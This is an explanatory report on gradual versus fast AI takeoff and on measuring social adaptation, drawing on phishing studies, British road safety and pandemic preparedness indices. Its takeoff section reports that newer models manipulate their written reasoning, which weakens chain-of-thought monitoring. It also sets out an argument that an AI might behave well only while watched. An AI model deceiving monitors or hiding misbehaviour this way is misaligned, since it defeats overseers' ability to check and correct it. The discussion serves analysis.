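# How to tell whether society is adapting to gradual AI progress

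## What does the case for gradual AI progress assume?

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated its speed on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with decades of inventions that build on one another, while Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff speeds*.

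Much optimism about AI assumes that progress will be gradual, so that legislatures, companies and ordinary people can adjust to each step before the next one arrives. That argument also depends on several other assumptions.

### What "slow" means

The word "slow" causes confusion because people use it in two different senses. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains. AI Impacts summarises his scale as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate.

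Christiano uses "slow" to describe the shape of the growth curve. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of what the world produces, doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. When he debated Yudkowsky in 2021, world output was doubling about every 25 years. A world could pass the test and still go from ordinary growth to yearly doubling in about five years, which is only "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. "Continuous" is a better word for what Christiano means, which is that no large gap separates one generation of systems from the next. This report uses "gradual takeoff" in the same sense, to mean that AI reaches and passes human ability through many intermediate steps, each visible in the world.

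Smooth progress may be faster than progress that comes in jumps. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* tentatively argues that it is, because useful intermediate systems speed up the work on their successors. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, followed by better systems that do 2%, then 5%, then 50%. A system that can do everything humans do could do all of it. Each generation can therefore arrive sooner than the last without a sudden jump in capability.

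This is also why Christiano insisted that slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful, and it will already be changing the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of Yudkowsky's comments on the essay and the conversation that followed, Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner". He pointed out that the effects come sooner relative to superintelligence, and the date of superintelligence is in dispute. Someone who believes in slow takeoff may well expect the effects at a later date than someone who believes in fast takeoff.

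How much warning would the economy give? Christiano later worked an example in a reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that

world output = human output + AI output,

and suppose that AI output triples every year. Set human output at 1. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total has already climbed from about 1 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output pushes it just past a doubling. The world passes the test, barely. Now let AI output grow tenfold a year. On the same arithmetic, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and in the four years before it AI adds only about an eighth to the world economy. AI output grew smoothly in both cases. In the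 second, anyone who was watching economic statistics had almost no notice.

Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, expected takeoff to be slower in the real world than in this model, mainly because people and AI systems produce more by working together than they would separately. Even so, he had raised his probability of a takeoff that was fast by his own test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of that probability in worlds close to the boundary between fast and gradual.

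### The argument in five premises

Suppose progress is gradual anyway. To get from there to safety, all of the following have to hold.

1. Capability increments are small and visible. (An increment is one step up in what AI systems can do, such as a new model that completes tasks its predecessor could not.)
2. Institutions notice the increments and understand what has changed.
3. Institutions respond, in a way that works, before the next increment calls for a different response.
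4. What people learn from present systems carries over to stronger ones.
5. Later progress does not undo the responses already in place.

The case needs all five premises to be true, so it can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give all five together a chance of about 33%.

That sum is a little unfair to a more modest version of the argument, that gradual progress is merely safer than a sudden jump. This version requires only that institutions make some use of the extra time, but it could still fail. Each increment that passes without disaster gives people a reason to discount warnings about the next one, so a population that had watched ten harmless releases might be less alert than one that had seen none. Gradual progress also spreads responsibility. The Astral Codex Ten essay points out that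 one actor would have complete control of a fast takeoff, whereas the outcome of a slow one depends on ordinary political and economic competition, with many chances to affect events and nobody in charge.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has built its release policy on this argument. Under this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI puts each system into public use, learns from what happens, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.)

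The claim is about how much time policymakers will have, and it leaves open whether they will use it. The same document seriously qualifies the third premise. Even if the transition starts slowly, OpenAI expects it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". Institutions would then have less time to adapt as the systems become stronger.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is more explicit about learning from earlier systems. OpenAI writes that it once pictured AGI as a single moment, and that it withheld its 2019 language model GPT-2 out of a caution that suited that picture. It now sees a series of increasingly useful systems and argues that, in such a world, developers make the next system safe by studying the present one. This policy assumes that lessons carry over from one system to the next, though OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are "useful but not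 definitive" for future ones.

Both the history and the inference have critics. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, cautiously, when it released that model in stages. If he is right, accepting gradual progress does not by itself settle how much caution each release deserves. The inference also assumes that people survive the mistakes they are supposed to learn from. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* rejects it outright, arguing that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, people should wait to build it until someone knows how to do so without that result.

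In OpenAI's documents, the fifth premise is a goal that has not yet been reached. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says that one of its core principles is to look for safety methods that work better as models grow more capable, but concedes that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* offers an analogy for the protections that society builds, observing that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, including seatbelts. A seatbelt that works in this year's car will also work in next year's, but safeguards for AI may not last in the same way.

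The case for gradual AI progress assumes that safeguards developed for earlier models will keep working as models improve, but at least one important safeguard seems not to. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to check what its models are doing. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports that its ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and have become much smarter even without writing it down. He adds that the next few years will probably bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones, and that he is concerned "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise. His report covers a technical safeguard at one company, and laws or professional habits may not weaken in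 the same way. Still, it is a clear case of later progress weakening an earlier response, even though OpenAI had set out to find safeguards that would hold up as models improved.

Nine months earlier, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman had called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions, and wrote that the world had done "a good job so far of mitigating the potential downsides". He offered no measure of this. Strictly speaking the two men do not contradict each other, since Altman was talking about harms up to 2025 and Pachocki about what comes next. (By 30 November 2026 Altman was proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.)

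### Smooth curves and surprised institutions

In his reply to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky grants that some quantity always changes continuously if one looks hard enough for it. The first nuclear pile, for example, was almost critical an hour before it went critical. But he argues that a pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones behaves nothing like a pile in which it produces 1.001, and that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways".

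The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but which outsiders can observe only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about an improved benchmark score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The rate of progress is the same throughout, and a historian with the right metric could later plot it as a smooth curve.

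Other parts of the objection concern institutions, and these matter more for adaptation. Yudkowsky doubts that a small event reliably comes before a large one and prepares people for it. His example is that there was no news story a tenth as big a year before 11 September 2001. He also doubts that attention produces the right response. In September 2021 he complained that, although Covid came in fairly predictable waves and the whole world was watching, the US drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace and rich countries were not scrambling to build more vaccine factories. That is harsh, given that regulators authorised the first vaccines within about a year of the outbreak, but the example does show that alarm doesn't necessarily lead to the particular measures an observer hoped for.

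He adds that institutions may misread the warning. An early system that partly understands its situation might avoid bad actions that its operators would detect, leading them to conclude that it was well behaved. A system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still have reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything would not need to hold back. If he is right, a clean record is weak evidence of good behaviour, because a system waiting for a chance to misbehave would have one too.

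Slow institutions can also make it harder for themselves to notice progress. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many useful systems off the market, so that the economy shows little sign of AI until some system no longer needs permission. A rule that delays a technology may well prevent harm, but it also removes some of the evidence that the technology has arrived.

Christiano argued mainly that AI becomes steadily more useful in any given field until its output is comparable to that of humans. He estimated that its impact would then take around a year to double, not weeks. In programming, for example, he said the world would get "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up coding a great deal before anything dramatic happened. He answered the objection that some human gatekeeper will always slow things down by saying that he was counting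 total output with all realistic bottlenecks included. He did accept that a sudden takeoff could happen if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds. That possibility is an argument for releasing systems early, since unused capability can build up and then take effect all at once.

Progress in coding has roughly matched Christiano's prediction. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes software systems that moved within a few years from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of more than an hour. Christiano's economic test remains open, since world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one. But he defends only the first premise in his reply, so one can accept all of it and still think that institutions will do very little as coding assistants improve year after year.

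### What present data can test

We can check noticing and responding (premises 2 and 3) by finding out when a system could first do something, when a regulator or an employer first acted on that, when the response began to work, and how much stronger the available systems had become by then. For systems already in use, this information exists, though some of it takes a lot of work to find.

We can check the size and visibility of past increments (premise 1), but not of future ones. The past is less reassuring than a smooth chart suggests, because some people see more of the progress than others. In November 2025, OpenAI called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". Pachocki's forecast of self-improving systems rests on internal results that outsiders cannot inspect.

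Researchers can test whether lessons carry over (premise 4) between any two existing generations of systems. For instance, they can check whether what companies learned from chatbots helped them with the later systems that operate computers. But the premise has to hold for systems much stronger than any in use today. If Yudkowsky is right about thresholds, a good record below the threshold is little evidence of what happens above it.

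Present data can refute the premise that responses are durable (premise 5), but cannot establish it. For example, OpenAI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen about fortyfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today will cost $25,000 in a year and $625 in two, so we can estimate when a safeguard will fail if it depends on few people being able to afford a capability. But a safeguard that has worked through three generations of models could still fail with the fourth.

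OpenAI's position in 2025 was conditional in the same way. It wrote that if AI behaves like a "normal technology", society gets a chance to adapt and conventional policy should work, but that if superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, typical regulation should not be expected to do much. A chart of AI capabilities cannot show which of these is happening.

Gradual AI progress gives a society time to adapt but doesn't ensure that it will. Two societies could receive the same models on the same dates, yet only one might use the months between releases to change its laws, working practices and defences so that a given capability does less harm than it would have done before. Both would have had a gradual takeoff. Both might also report little damage so far, if the early systems were too weak to do much, and daily life in both might carry on much as before, as OpenAI said it did when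 AI went past the popular idea of the Turing test. Other evidence is therefore needed to tell which society is adapting.

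## What counts as adapting?

A society adapts to an AI capability when it changes in ways that reduce the expected harm from a given level of use of that capability. This definition follows a 2024 paper by Bernardi and co-authors, who contrast adaptation with the more familiar policy of controlling which AI systems companies build and who can access them. They argue that such controls sometimes fail, block good uses along with bad ones, and become less feasible as more developers learn to build advanced systems. A society that adapts assumes that people already have the capability.

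Bernardi and co-authors divide the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. One example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a particular person and uses details of their life or job to win their trust. A company trains a language model that can research a stranger and write a convincing email (development). The model spreads, as a paid service or a free download (diffusion). A criminal uses it to write to a payroll clerk at a hospital (use). The clerk types a password into a fake login page (initial harm). The criminal then locks the hospital's computers and demands a ransom, and surgeons have to cancel operations (impact).

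Controls on AI systems affect how they are developed and how they spread. Adaptation deals with what happens after that, and takes three forms. Avoidance discourages or prevents harmful use by people who have the capability, for instance by prosecuting phishers. Defence acts after the use but before the initial harm, as a mail filter does. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for instance by restoring a hospital's records from a backup. The advice from a large phishing experiment in 2026 covers all three. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the experimenters work, they want people to make personal information harder to link together online, employers to include personalised attacks in staff training, and everyone to apply containment measures on the assumption that attackers will get into some accounts.

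In this account, a society adapts by repeating a cycle: it identifies and forecasts risks, finds and evaluates possible responses, then puts the best ones into practice and measures whether they work. Bernardi and co-authors call a society resilient if it is good at running this cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, instead uses "resilience" as the broad term and "adaptation" only for the part of it that makes a society less vulnerable to future shocks, so restoring a backup would count as recovery. The broader sense of "adaptation" suits the argument about gradual progress better because it includes recovery, and a hospital that can restore its records in an hour has made phishing less harmful.

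### Turning the definition into arithmetic

The definition compares the harm a society suffers with the harm it would have suffered without responding. In symbols:

H = N × c × a

Observed harm is H = N × c × a, where N is the amount of use, c is the average harm each use would do if nobody responded, and a is the share of that harm left after society's response. Adaptation is a fall in a, which is 1 when the response prevents none of the harm and 0 when it prevents all of it.

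Suppose people in a country use AI to write a million personalised emails in a year, for purposes ranging from birthday greetings to fraud. Without any response, the average email would do $10 of harm (nearly all would do none, and a few would do a great deal). Filters, police work and backups prevent 40% of this harm, so the country loses $6 million and a, the share of potential harm that still occurs, is 0.6. The next year, use triples to three million emails, and better models double the potential harm to $20 per email. Losses triple to $18 million, but potential harm rises sixfold to $60 million, so a falls to 0.3. This fall means the country has adapted, even though its losses rose.

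The country's improvement is visible only in comparison with the $36 million it would have lost if its response had stayed the same. Judged by total losses alone, the country would seem to be failing. Dividing losses by use doesn't help much, since the harm per email was $6 in both years.

Still, the victims lost three times as much as the year before, so a society can adapt even as its losses grow. To hold losses at $6 million, the country would have had to reduce a to 0.1.

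N has to include harmless uses as well as attacks. If it counted only attacks, arresting a gang of phishers would lower N without changing a, so the measure would miss avoidance. Published figures mostly count attacks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a paper on AI-written phishing, reports 1,003,924 recorded phishing attacks for the first quarter of 2025. Using that number for N would measure only defence and remedy, and would cover all phishing, whether or not AI was involved.

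One can also calculate a by multiplying separate factors for avoidance, defence and remedy. If avoidance leaves 80% of the potential harm, defence lets through half of that, and remedy leaves three quarters of what gets through, then a = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3. A country with poor filters and excellent backups could reach the same figure, so a single failed safeguard does not show that a society is failing to adapt.

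### Why losses alone cannot reveal adaptation

Now suppose we know only that the country's use and losses both tripled. This tells us only that c × a stayed the same. It may be that c doubled and a halved, as in the example, or that neither changed. The emails may also have become half as dangerous while the country became twice as bad at protecting itself. The figures for use and losses would be identical in all three cases, so someone has to measure c separately.

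Experiments are one way to start measuring c for phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. In the control group, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues reported the experiment behind the Berlin advice in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They tested 7,700 people and found that AI-written spear phishing had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing. If researchers repeated such tests on similar people with each new generation of models, they could roughly track c over time.

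The click rate in a phishing study would be a very rough measure of losses, because most people who click lose nothing. The participants have also spent years hearing about phishing, so their click rate already reflects part of society's response. If the next generation of models also got 54% of participants to click, the models might be no more persuasive, or they might be much more persuasive and the public warier.

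One way round this is to fix a baseline. Engineers could keep a copy of a hospital's 2024 mail filter and test 2027 attacks against it. Then c is the harm per use against 2024 defences, and a is 1 in 2024 by definition. This works for software, but the public can't be preserved as it was in 2024. For people, the nearest substitute is a control group that goes without the new protection.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month controlled trial at UC San Diego Health, which sent ten different simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Most of those who clicked landed on a training page, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

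The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. If a hospital sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June, its click rate would drop sharply even if nobody had learned anything, because c would have fallen while a stayed the same. Comparing trained staff with a control group does measure a. The control group's click rate averaged about 13.8% over the ten emails, and the trained staff's was on average 1.7 percentage points lower. The training therefore left roughly 88% of the clicks in place, a disappointing result that puts a at about 0.88 for this one safeguard and this one measure.

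Few AI harms have anything comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harm is limited for most AI risks, and finds little concrete evidence on whether most protective measures work against them. So for most risks, H is uncertain too.

### Four stages of response

A fall in *a* comes at the end of a process. Somebody notices a problem, somebody decides what to do, people carry out the decision, and the harm may then fall. Bernardi and co-authors combine carrying out a response and measuring its effect into a single step of their cycle. The two are better kept separate, because a response can stall after any stage.

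People often notice a problem without acting on it. BIFOLD reports the phishing researchers' conclusion that current defences are not equipped for automated attacks of this kind, but a security manager could agree and still leave the budget unchanged. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the damage it did. Bernardi and co-authors suggest that such delays may occur because understanding doesn't spread beyond specialists, institutions lack the money or skill to act, or countries fail to coordinate.

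A decision, in turn, may go largely unimplemented. UC San Diego Health requires all its staff to take a security course every year, but on average only 84% were up to date when the simulated phishing emails arrived. Users who clicked on one were given further training, but more than half of those sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material.

Even when people follow a policy, the harm it targets may not decrease. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the annual course and how likely they were to click on a phishing email. Employees who clicked and then completed an interactive version of the training were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but this may only be because careful people are more likely to finish their training. Those who completed the static version did worse afterwards.

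An auditor who checked only whether staff had taken the annual course would have given this employer a score of 84%. Every indicator of adaptation measures one of the four stages, and the early stages are usually the easiest to count, so a country can get credit on a national preparedness index for a strategy that nobody has carried out. The same problem can affect measurements of response lag, the time from when a capability or harm appears to when a response works in practice. A seatbelt law protects people only once they wear the belts, so the lag should be measured to that point rather than to the date the law passed.

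### Adoption and luck

Adoption rates alone can't show whether society is adapting to AI, though people often treat them as a sign that it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines adoption as the point at which people or organisations start using a new technology in their operations or daily practices. A hospital that gives every clerk an AI assistant has adopted AI, but whether it has adapted depends on what else it did. If the assistant can open emails and act on them, and nobody has restricted what it may do, the hospital has given attackers a new target, which raises N without lowering a. If the hospital starts using an AI filter that catches more phishing, it has both adopted AI and adapted to it.

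Luck is harder to rule out. The definition concerns expected harm, but a society observes only one of the outcomes that could have happened. Suppose disastrous attacks on a country's hospitals happen at random, once every two years on average. About 61% of years will then pass without one. If the country adapts and halves the rate, about 78% will. A year without an attack is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely in a country that has adapted as in one that has not. Someone who began with even odds that the country had adapted would need more than nine such years in a row to reach odds of ten to one. By then the AI systems would have changed a great deal, and the rate of attacks presumably would have changed too.

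Short records can mislead even when the harm is common. In the UC San Diego Health trial, 9.7% of staff clicked on a phishing link in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. A one-month record would have missed most of the staff who were vulnerable to phishing.

### Why fewer British children died on the roads

Between 1971 and 1990, traffic in Britain nearly doubled, while the number of children killed on the roads each year nearly halved. If N is the volume of traffic, then c × a, the number of child deaths per unit of traffic, fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. *Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 2023) compares its figures with those for 1923 and finds half as many child deaths a year, despite more than 25 times as much traffic. By this measure, Britain seems to have adapted very well to the growth in traffic.

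*One False Move*, a 1990 study by Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg for the Policy Studies Institute, argued that parents had seen that the roads were dangerous and had kept their children away from them. In 1971, 80% of the English seven- and eight-year-olds in its survey were allowed to go to school without an adult, compared with 9% by 1990. The institute's *Children's independent mobility*, which revisits the study, adds that driving children to school made the streets more dangerous for those who still walked.

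Between 1985 and 1992, child pedestrian deaths in England and Wales fell by 37% relative to population but by only 24% per mile walked. This implies that children were walking about 17% less, which accounts for roughly two fifths of the 37% decline. Safer roads don't explain all of the fall per mile either, since a child who walks with a parent is probably safer than one who walks alone.

If deaths are the only harm that counts, Britain adapted, because fewer children died at a given level of traffic. But this safety depended on children giving up their freedom to go out and parents spending hours escorting them. H has to include such losses, or a society can score well simply by giving things up. The losses were also avoidable. The same researchers found that West German children in comparable areas had much more independence, although car ownership was higher there.

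AI could produce the same pattern. If people stop opening emails from strangers, they will lose less to phishing, but email will also become less useful to anyone with an honest reason to write to a stranger. To tell whether people are better protected or are just avoiding risky activities, researchers would have to track how much people still do the things that expose them to harm.

### Harm that moves out of the records

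A society can also appear to adapt because the harm has moved to people whom nobody counts. Road casualties again show the size of the problem. NICE's *Public health need and practice*, a document from England's health guidance body, notes that estimates based on the national travel survey put casualties at around three times the number in the police data. If r is the share of harm that reaches the records, then

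recorded harm = r × N × c × a

and a fall in r looks exactly like a fall in a. Suppose a bank stops refunding customers whom fraudsters have tricked into making payments. The bank's losses will drop at once, although its customers have lost as much as before. Or suppose that large companies buy better mail filters and criminals turn to small charities, which have no security staff and report nothing. The companies' incident reports would show a success. Only a survey that included the charities would show where the attacks had gone.

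## Have measures of preparedness predicted how societies cope?

Few AI harms have yet caused losses that anyone can count reliably, and waiting for losses from the worst of them, such as an attack with an engineered virus, would be too dangerous. Researchers can instead measure in advance what ought to help, such as trained staff, emergency plans and hospital beds. They have scored countries this way for pandemics and natural disasters, and began doing so for AI in 2025. The AI scores have not yet been tested in a large AI disaster, but researchers can compare the pandemic scores with how countries fared during COVID-19.

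### Scoring a country

AI companies mostly assess risk by testing what a model can do, although the same model will do more damage in some countries than in others. To fill this gap, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose scoring the country as well, under three headings. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Coping capacity is the resources that let it absorb a shock and recover soon afterwards. Adaptive capacity is its ability to plan for and adjust to risks over years. Their prototype deals with two kinds of attack, and these are some of its indicators:

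| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of firms that have had cyber incidents | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; how widely people install security updates; number of security professionals | Stockpiles of medicines; training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future security staff; standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term emergency planning |

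Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a society would suffer if it made no meaningful response. In the arithmetic of adaptation, this is N × c, the amount of use multiplied by the harm from each use. They decided that this definition would be precise but too hard to put into practice. Their framework instead records factors that should lower a, the share of harm left after society responds, without estimating a itself.

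They tried it on Australia, using public data. Some figures look worrying. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Cyber incidents had affected 30.5% of its businesses with ten or more employees, against an average of 19.5%. Other figures look good, including infant mortality, which is below the OECD average. Some entries are improvised. Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, stand in for the number of security professionals, and the AI model Claude gave a B-minus to the country's plan for chemical and biological incidents.

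Gandhi and colleagues could not tell from any of this whether Australia was ready. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no matching data for other countries, so they did not attempt a total score. Many of their sources were rankings, which compare countries but don't establish whether any of them is safe. For example, Australia ranked second in the world on safeguards for risky biological research with a score of 50%, even though it does not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

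A country can also rank highly while its practice is poor. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but in 2024 only 15% of Australian government entities had the required security practices in place. The 15% figure is easier to interpret than the ranking because the government had already specified what it expected.

The exercise was more useful as a checklist. It identified thin medical stockpiles, the lack of DNA screening and the government's poor compliance with its own cybersecurity rules, all of which Australia could fix without knowing its overall score.

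### Scoring a company

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. It assesses how a company's choices affect everyone else's resilience. Of its 16 indicators, four concern vulnerability (such as how much an agent may do without human approval), four concern coping capacity (such as whether someone can halt the agent), and eight concern adaptive capacity (such as whether the company reports incidents publicly).

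They tested these on 21 of Microsoft's public documents, searching for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant excerpts. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes an unusual amount about how it governs AI, which makes gaps in its documents more informative. The documents thoroughly covered safety measures that also serve something Microsoft sells or needs, such as verifying an agent's identity, logging its actions and testing its abilities. They were weak on measures that could cost the company money or limit its freedom, including commitments to shut systems down in an emergency, public reports of incidents and redress for people harmed by agents.

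Counting the excerpts would have given a different impression. Risk thresholds had 25 excerpts, more than any other indicator. But Microsoft does not rule out deploying a model that reaches its "critical" tier, which includes fully automating AI research and development. Such a model would receive "further review and mitigations". Another 15 excerpts concerned remediation, but Microsoft generally uses that word for fixing security problems, not for compensating people. Simons and colleagues noticed this because they read the passages. An automated keyword scorecard might well have missed it, and a company could raise its score on such a scorecard by publishing more.

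Simons and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of public documents. A company may have measures it doesn't document, and the measures it does document may not work or may not have been carried out. The researchers think undocumented measures are less likely to be in place than documented ones. That seems reasonable in general, though a company might have good reasons to keep some emergency procedures secret. They also suggest checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. Until somebody does this, the profile shows only what Microsoft tells the public, and its connection to harm is a hypothesis.

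### The index that put the United States first

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, around the time the COVID-19 pandemic began. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 using public information. The scores covered how well each country could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and public trust.

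The United States ranked first for pandemic preparedness and the United Kingdom second. Patel and Sridhar (2021) observed in *Toward better pandemic preparedness* that, two years later, the United States had the highest Covid-19 death toll in the world, at more than 700,000. The United Kingdom had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had suggested would be a good outcome.

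Total deaths prove little because large countries have more of them, but death rates at first showed much the same pattern. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores on the index with their deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found a correlation of +0.31. Correlations run from −1 to +1, and a negative one would have meant that better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates. The correlation was also positive, at +0.37, for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the World Health Organization (WHO) runs.

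*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) reports a more careful test, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. It used estimates of infections and deaths that allowed for under-reporting, and adjusted for age, income, altitude, the seasons and other background factors. None of the 12 measures of preparedness it tested was meaningfully associated with how many people caught the virus or with what share of those infected died. Joseph Dieleman, one of the researchers, said in Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong* that the team had searched the data hard for a relationship.

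Higher trust did go with fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that, if the relationship was causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have reduced global infections by about 40%. They estimated a reduction of about 13% if the same were done for trust in government.

### What changed when researchers corrected the deaths

Well-prepared countries tend to count their dead more completely, so a prepared country can look worse than an unprepared one that lost more people. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) studied the deaths missing from official COVID-19 figures for the first wave in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. Of all the components of the Global Health Security Index (GHSI), the detection score was the most consistent predictor of these missing deaths.

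Prepared countries also tend to be rich and to have older populations. Bollyky and colleagues found that age alone explained about 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died.

A further analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, corrected for these problems one at a time. With income held constant, each 10% increase in a country's index score was associated with a reported death rate about 3% higher at 300 days after its first reported case. Correcting for missing deaths changed this to a rate 7% lower, and also correcting for age changed it to 10% lower. Only the last estimate was close to statistically significant.

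Timing mattered too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Two evaluators using the same index, countries and method a year apart could have reached opposite conclusions.

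The most favourable of the large studies is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023). For each of 183 countries, they divided excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) by the number the country would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 15,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 10,000, gets a ratio of 1.5. Countries' index scores had a correlation of +0.11 with excess death rates before this correction for age, and −0.39 with the corrected ratios. Holding income constant, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, a sizeable difference when the world average was 1.79.

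Ledesma and colleagues conclude that preparation saves lives, but their result depends on which estimates of deaths they use. They took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. When they substituted estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the relationship between preparedness and deaths disappeared. According to Bollyky and colleagues, the institute's modellers estimated how far countries under-reported deaths partly from other characteristics of those countries, so some of the apparent benefit of preparedness could come from the model. Some of the researchers also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index, according to the GHS Index website, but they did publish the check that weakens their own finding.

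### Preparedness or wealth?

Even a real correlation between preparedness scores and outcomes might have little to do with preparedness. Dieleman and several of his co-authors argued in 2024 that any test of such scores must properly account for national income. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covered 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all the countries, higher preparedness scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant.

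This can happen because the advanced economies scored about 58 on average, while the emerging ones scored about 47 and suffered more deaths early on. A line drawn through both groups slopes downwards even if the score makes no difference within either group. Jang and colleagues suggest that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor among similar countries. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, so their study does not show that preparedness is useless.

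Some evidence does support the index. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson report a 2025 study that analysed 142 mainland jurisdictions separately from 47 islands and controlled for income and corruption. A mainland jurisdiction that scored ten points higher could expect about 27% fewer excess deaths. On islands, the score did not predict excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many could close their borders. The study counted the United Kingdom, which ranked second on the index in 2019, as an island, so it belongs to the group for which the index was not predictive.

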